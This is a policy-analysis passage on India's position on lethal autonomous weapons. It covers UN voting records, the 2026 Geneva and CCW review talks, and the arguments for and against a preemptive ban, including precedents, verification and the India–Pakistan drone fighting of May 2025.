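The full Assembly votes again on each resolution after the committee has approved it. The first committee tally below comes from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023). The last two December tallies come from the UN General Assembly's own records, both titled *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024 and 2025).

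| Vote | For | Against | Abstaining | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Against |
| Assembly, 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Against |
| Committee, 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | Abstained |
| Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | In favour |
| Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Not confirmed |

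Carnegie counts five votes against in December 2023, but that appears to be the committee's figure from the month before. In October 2026 the committee backed another resolution with 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. How India voted that time is unclear.

### Geneva in 2026

On 15 June 2026, Ambassador Charanjeet Singh told a UN meeting in Geneva that accountability for decisions on the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", NDTV reported. He was speaking at informal exchanges on military AI in general, outside the GGE. His statement repeated the principle on human responsibility that states agreed under Gill in 2018. Singh also presented an Indian framework for "trustworthy AI in defence", built around reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. He warned that the growing number of separate initiatives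 could produce competing rules.

The GGE was then finishing a three-year mandate to formulate the elements of an instrument. In March, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that the draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told her that further delay could leave states "overtaken by technological developments". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

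Campaigners complained that the United States and Russia had weakened that report. Civilsdaily, an Indian exam-coaching site, says Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, also named India among the opponents. This second-hand evidence is weak and does not show which passages India resisted, if any.

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

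Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how delegations weakened the proposal. By Thursday evening, they had put its main parts in square brackets to show that they had not agreed on them. Its supporters then gave up the promise of a protocol in stages, accepting first an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol" and later one with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

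The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years, without settling whether it will be binding. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julian Thöni, was hopeful in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). He expected the work to establish which weapons IHL forbids and which ones states can regulate. Løvold regards the outcome as a failure and thinks states that want a treaty will have to pursue it elsewhere. Not calling the work a negotiation may matter less than the dispute suggests, because Russia could have blocked the final text of a negotiation too. Dropping "prohibitions and restrictions" was probably the greater loss, because those words would have made the instrument's purpose clear to delegates.

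No statement by India at the conference could be found, and neither Løvold nor AFP mentions one. India evidently did not block the decision. It had little reason to, since the work stays in the CCW, proceeds by consensus and leaves the legal form open, as India had wanted.

### What has stayed constant, and what has moved

India has consistently sought to balance military necessity with humanitarian concerns, and since at least 2023 it has insisted that this be done in the CCW. Its concern about the technology gap has also lasted, but the focus has changed. Verma presented the gap as a danger of the weapons themselves. Singh, speaking eleven years later if Verma's speech dates from 2015, was more concerned that rules on AI could entrench the gap, and he asked for "equitable access" to the technology.

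India's position has changed most on whether the weapons might save lives. Verma warned against presuming that they would reduce casualties. In the 2025 working paper, India asked states to take into account that more precise targeting "could reduce collateral damage and loss of civilian life". The two positions are compatible, since "could" is not a presumption, but India now emphasizes the possible benefit rather than the need for caution about it.

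India preferred to wait on rules in 2017, but it supported a political declaration in 2023 and a narrow prohibition in 2025. It has not said that the prohibition must be legally binding. Its votes in New York make this change look faster than its statements in Geneva do, because the sponsors of the resolutions had also moved closer to India's position by 2025.

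## Should India back a preemptive ban?

India's 2025 proposal would prohibit only weapons that no army could use lawfully. A preemptive ban would go much further, because states would renounce LAWS, or a large class of them, before the weapons came into general use. India would gain from such a ban if China and Pakistan also kept to it, but could end up worse off if they did not. Mohanty expected the weapons to spread regardless of what diplomats agreed.

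### Mohanty's case for building the weapons

Mohanty doubts a ban for strategic as well as legal reasons. In the ORF brief, he thought autonomous weapons could offset India's conventional military superiority in its region. He expected Pakistan to seek them for that purpose and probably get them from China, which he believed had a significant head start. He did not expect the Geneva talks to slow anyone's development of these weapons, and several governments had already said they were willing to use them.

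Mohanty described India's diplomacy at the time as hedging. India asked for more deliberation while trying to keep the existing balance of conventional power. He thought this might be sound in the short term but could not last, because the balance would shift as the talks went on.

Mohanty wanted Indian companies such as Infosys and Tata Technologies to work with the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's military research agency, on developing and weaponising autonomous systems. Because India lagged behind, he thought it should also import technology, mainly from the United States. Export controls were an obstacle, including those that member states coordinate on arms and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. He therefore called for an international regime that would permit the transfer of key technologies for lethal autonomous weapons. India joined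 the Wassenaar Arrangement in December 2017, so export controls are probably less of an obstacle now.

The call for freer transfers is hard to reconcile with Mohanty's main worry. Rules that let the United States sell this technology to India would also let China sell it to Pakistan, unless they treated the two buyers differently, and India has long objected to arms control that discriminates between states.

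Mohanty did not repeat the strategic argument in his 2017 article for The Wire, and he took no side there on a ban.

### The case for a ban

At the end of 2017, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a protocol within two years that would ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, according to its coordinator, Wareham (2018), in *Report on Activities*. The campaigners argue that governments should act before these weapons become common, because a weapon is much harder to give up once armed forces have bought it and planned around it. Many AI researchers also warned that these weapons could become as cheap and widespread as the Kalashnikov rifle.

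Pakistan was the first state to call for a ban, in 2013. In 2016 it argued that programmers could never make LAWS comply with IHL, however sophisticated the technology, that the weapons would leave nobody accountable, and that they would make it easier to go to war. India made a milder version of the last point in its own statement that April, warning against anything that would encourage states to use force because they expected fewer casualties.

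Writing in The Wire, Sukumar of ORF attributed Pakistan's position to its nuclear strategy. Pakistan wants India to believe that even a limited conventional attack could lead to nuclear war. If India could use machines to patrol the Line of Control in Kashmir and raid across it, it would risk fewer soldiers and might strike more readily. Pakistan would also find it harder to alarm other governments about nuclear war if fewer people were fighting. Sukumar therefore expected LAWS to favour India, whereas Mohanty expected Pakistan to want them to catch up. Both could be right at different stages, since a weapon that favours the first country to have it may favour the poorer one once it becomes cheap.

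Pakistan's arguments could be right whatever its motives. The campaign also had some expert support. According to Wareham, the experts on the technical panel at the November 2017 session broadly accepted that states could ban the weapons without hindering civilian work on the technology, which Mohanty thought a ban would harm. Two speakers thought inspectors could verify a ban much as they verify the ban on chemical weapons, with industry's help. Mohanty attended the session but does not mention these views in his article.

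The campaign's list of states supporting a ban had reached 22 by the end of that session, after Brazil, Iraq and Uganda joined it. Brazil was included although its statement did not clearly ask for a ban. The list had grown to 30 by October 2019.

More recent counts are higher, but they don't show how many states would still accept a complete ban. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counted 130 countries that supported a legally binding instrument to regulate autonomous weapons. *The Political Landscape* (2025) had counted 129 in favour, 12 opposed and 54 undecided. Fewer governments backed negotiations. In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 76, including 70 of the CCW's 128 member states.

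The campaign now asks for less than it did in 2017. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to require meaningful human control over the others. Such a treaty could let navies keep their missile-defence guns, which Mohanty also wanted to exempt.

It is also getting late for a ban to be preemptive. ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes the weapons as "already a reality". Activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones that can strike independently had appeared in a few conflict zones, but that armed forces had not deployed them widely.

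### Rules without a ban

Several Indian analysts agree with Mohanty that a ban is unwise or unrealistic, but want rules that he would have left out. Reddy (2016) is the closest to him on strategy. In *India and the Challenge of Autonomous Weapons*, published a month after Mohanty's brief, he too wanted India to build the weapons. He argued that a ban would be premature because nobody yet knew what forms automation would take, so a ban would have to be worded so broadly that it would halt almost all military research on automation.

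Unlike Mohanty, Reddy wanted international rules on development and trade as well as use. He worried that insurgents would get the technology, which freer transfers would make easier. He also thought it would be highly unethical for India to deploy such weapons along its borders before settling who is liable when they kill civilians. Since international rules might come too late, he argued that India should write its own first and use them to influence everyone else's. He pointed out that a country can develop or even export a weapon without deploying it, an option Mohanty didn't consider.

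In *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons* (2020), Trisha Ray, then a researcher at ORF, is more sympathetic to India's caution and calls its position "ambivalent by design". The position preserves India's freedom to develop useful weapons and protects a young AI industry from rules that might also cover civilian products. Ray thinks hedging can last as a policy, while Mohanty saw it as a way to buy time.

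Trisha Ray also raises accountability at home, which is missing from Mohanty's strategic argument. She says the Indian authorities' use of facial recognition to identify protesters gives people a reason to fear autonomous weapons in the state's hands. In a 2019 online Ipsos poll, half of Indian respondents supported fully autonomous weapons, a larger share than in any other country surveyed, while 37% opposed them, mostly over accountability.

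The Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, offers the most detailed proposals. Takshashila Institution's *A Proposed Stance for India on LAWS*, from November 2025, contains six draft articles:

- Define LAWS by their ability to operate autonomously, so that a weapon does not escape the rules merely because a person supervises it.
- Limit how long and over how large an area they can operate, with a clear chain of accountability.
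- Allow weapons that can loiter for long periods no autonomy in attacking targets, and restrict those with large explosive payloads.
- Keep LAWS out of nuclear forces.
- Write separate rules for land, sea and air.
- Seek a binding treaty once states have widely adopted these principles.

The loitering limit is the most useful of these. A weapon that waits for hours over a wide area will come across more things it could mistake for its target, the problem illustrated earlier with the bus. The limit also restricts what engineers may build into a weapon, so it goes beyond Mohanty's rules on use. The proposals are less clear about whether fully autonomous lethal weapons should exist at all. A table of risks puts them in the "unacceptable" category, yet the text treats a ban as improbable and proposes conditions for using them.

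Madhavan (2025) takes a position closer to Mohanty's in an earlier Takshashila paper, *Revisiting Arms Control Paradigms in the Age of LAWS*. She opposes restrictions on Indian research or access to technology, and considers binding rules premature until armies have used LAWS extensively in combat. By then a treaty could no longer be preemptive, and the armies using the weapons would have more reason to resist it.

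### Can law stop a weapon before it spreads?

The CCW's Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is a test of Mohanty's claim that policy cannot restrain development. Member states adopted it in 1995, and campaigners cite it as a preemptive ban. It prohibits using laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, or transferring them to any state or armed group. India, China, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have all accepted it, and no army is known to have brought such weapons into general use.

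The protocol is a direct counterexample to one of Mohanty's objections. Lasers had many civilian and military uses in 1995, from surgery to range-finding. The drafters left those uses alone by prohibiting only weapons designed for one purpose, and they didn't need to wait until the technology stopped changing to do so.

But the protocol does not prohibit development or production. When states adopted it, a Chinese company was already marketing a laser that could damage eyesight, so the law came after the first weapons but before they spread. The protocol is closer to Mohanty's approach than campaigners usually acknowledge, because its main rule governs use. It differs from his approach on transfers, which he wanted to make easier.

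It is also uncertain how much the law achieved. Madhavan attributes the success of the ban partly to the low military value of blinding lasers, which also horrified people. She rates the military value of LAWS as high for the states able to build them. But states also agreed to ban chemical weapons and landmines, which she rates as of medium value, so governments can be willing to renounce weapons that have some military use. The landmine treaty is a weaker precedent because China, India, Russia and the United States never joined.

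LAWS are also harder to identify than blinding lasers. A laser built to blind people differs physically from a range-finder, but a drone that waits for an operator's approval may be identical to one that doesn't. Madhavan gives the example of a Turkish Kargu-2 drone that, according to a UN report, may have hunted down soldiers in Libya without a human command. Turkey denied that the drone had operated autonomously, and someone watching the attack could not have told whether it had.

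The precedent therefore disproves the claim that law cannot stop a weapon from spreading, but it gives only limited support to a general ban on LAWS. It better supports a narrow ban defined by purpose, such as one on autonomous weapons designed to attack people. Even that would deprive India of the main use Reddy sees for the weapons, guarding borders with machines like South Korea's SGR-1 sentry gun, because their targets would be people. He noted that India had lost 883 soldiers to the weather on the Siachen Glacier alone since 1984, and had recorded more than 175 infiltration attempts across the Line of Control in 2014. But unarmed sensors could do some of the guarding, and soldiers in a heated post could approve any shot.

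### Would a ban bind China and Pakistan?

A treaty binds only the states that join it. Pakistan might well join, since it has submitted proposals for a binding agreement that would prohibit some LAWS and regulate others. Reddy warned that Pakistan's call for a ban might not be sincere, because it had also proposed a nuclear-free South Asia while developing nuclear weapons. India could test Pakistan's sincerity at little risk by offering to accept a prohibition once Pakistan and China had both ratified it.

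China is the harder case because in 2018 it called for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons but not on developing them. Elsa Kania, a China specialist whom Trisha Ray quotes, thought this was unlikely to stop Beijing from building its own, and Human Rights Watch lists China among the countries investing heavily in them. Mohanty draws much the same distinction between use and development, so his approach could leave India facing a stronger neighbour that has stockpiled these weapons and promised not to use them.

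Verification would be difficult even if both neighbours joined. Inspectors can count drones and measure their range, but an army could remove the need for human approval with a software update. The chemical weapons inspections that the experts mentioned in 2017 cover substances and factories, which are harder to hide than software. A ban on transfers would have a similar weakness, because China could sell Pakistan a remotely controlled drone and send the update later. It would still outlaw open sales of complete systems, which Mohanty feared most.

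India's support alone would not produce a treaty. Human Rights Watch (2025) listed India, Israel, Russia and the United States as the states that had most often used the consensus rule to block negotiations. If India stopped objecting, the others could still block them, as Russia did in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) cites the Guardian's observation that the CCW has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. The CCW's last protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

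Stop Killer Robots points to Article 8 of the CCW as a way around the deadlock. Any member can propose a new protocol, and a negotiating conference must follow if a majority agrees. A majority is 65 states, fewer than the 70 that already support negotiations. The conference might still have to adopt its text by consensus, as the 1980 conference that wrote the CCW did, so the procedure could start negotiations without guaranteeing a result.

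India therefore has good reason not to renounce all LAWS on its own or under a treaty that China ignores. It has much less reason to oppose a narrow ban on use and transfer that would take effect for India only after its neighbours had joined, since India would give up nothing if they refused.

### India's advantage and the fighting of May 2025

Mohanty wanted India to build LAWS to protect its superiority over Pakistan. But if the weapons help weaker armies catch up, they could shrink India's lead even if both countries have them. An Indian programme might prevent the worst outcome, in which only Pakistan has them, without restoring that lead. A ban that both sides obeyed would preserve the lead better. Mohanty's argument for building LAWS therefore depends almost entirely on his belief that a ban would fail.

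India is weaker than China, which Mohanty discusses mainly as Pakistan's supplier, so autonomous weapons might help India against China in the way he feared they would help Pakistan against India. Reddy thought autonomous systems could watch the long, thinly inhabited border with China better than patrols do. He also warned that a fixed sentry gun amounts to permanent infrastructure on disputed land, that deploying it could raise tensions, and that India would have to expect China and Pakistan to do the same.

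India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, and both used drones on a larger scale than either had before. India's forces used the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. India's military said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, and Indian officials identified some of them as Turkish. Pakistan also flew Chinese-made fighters. Mohanty was right that Pakistan could buy advanced weapons abroad quickly enough to matter.

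None of this shows that either side used LAWS. A drone that flies a programmed route to fixed coordinates does not select its target, and with many loitering munitions an operator chooses the target on a screen. The Harop can work that way, but it can also home in on radar signals by itself, which may count as selecting a target. Public accounts do not establish how India's forces used it. The fighting is good evidence that cheap uncrewed weapons spread fast in South Asia, but it offers little evidence about what autonomy would add.

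It also leaves the question of escalation open. Drones let both governments strike without risking pilots, which may have helped them avoid something worse, but they also made it easier to attack many places at once. Sukumar's prediction that machines would make India readier to strike fits the use of drones to spare pilots, but India also used crewed aircraft and missiles, so it was evidently willing to strike without LAWS. An autonomous weapon that picked the wrong target could also widen a conflict between two nuclear powers before either government knew why. Madhavan expects fear of such errors to make advanced armed forces cautious, though they may be least cautious in a crisis, when commanders have the least time.

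### Will people keep the decision to engage?

Mohanty's brief includes a forecast that people may continue to carry out the final step of an attack because automating it saves little time. The forecast comes from a 2012 Wall Street Journal article by Werner Dahm, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force. Mohanty attributes it to "at least one school of thought" and does not fully endorse it.

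The reasoning works for a single slow attack. If a drone crew spends 20 minutes finding and tracking a vehicle and 20 seconds deciding whether to fire, automating the decision saves less than 2% of the time. It fails for a ship with 30 seconds before a missile hits, where the same decision would take two thirds of the time left. The Phalanx gun had automated that decision decades before Mohanty wrote. Elsewhere in the brief, he says rapid threats may make LAWS essential at sea and in the air.

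It also fails when one person controls many weapons. An operator who spends 20 seconds on each attack needs more than 13 minutes to approve forty. If an enemy jams the link, the weapon cannot get approval however quickly the operator decides. Armies therefore have reasons to automate the decision that have little to do with saving seconds in a single attack. Ten years later, activists describe limited deployment, which is consistent with the forecast but doesn't show that Dahm's reason was right.

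If the forecast is correct, however, it weakens Mohanty's case against a ban. Armed forces would lose little by promising that a person will decide whether to engage a target. India could still automate surveillance, targeting and damage assessment, where Mohanty expected a significant advantage. The promise would be most of a handicap in missile defence, but a ban limited to weapons that target people would not apply there.
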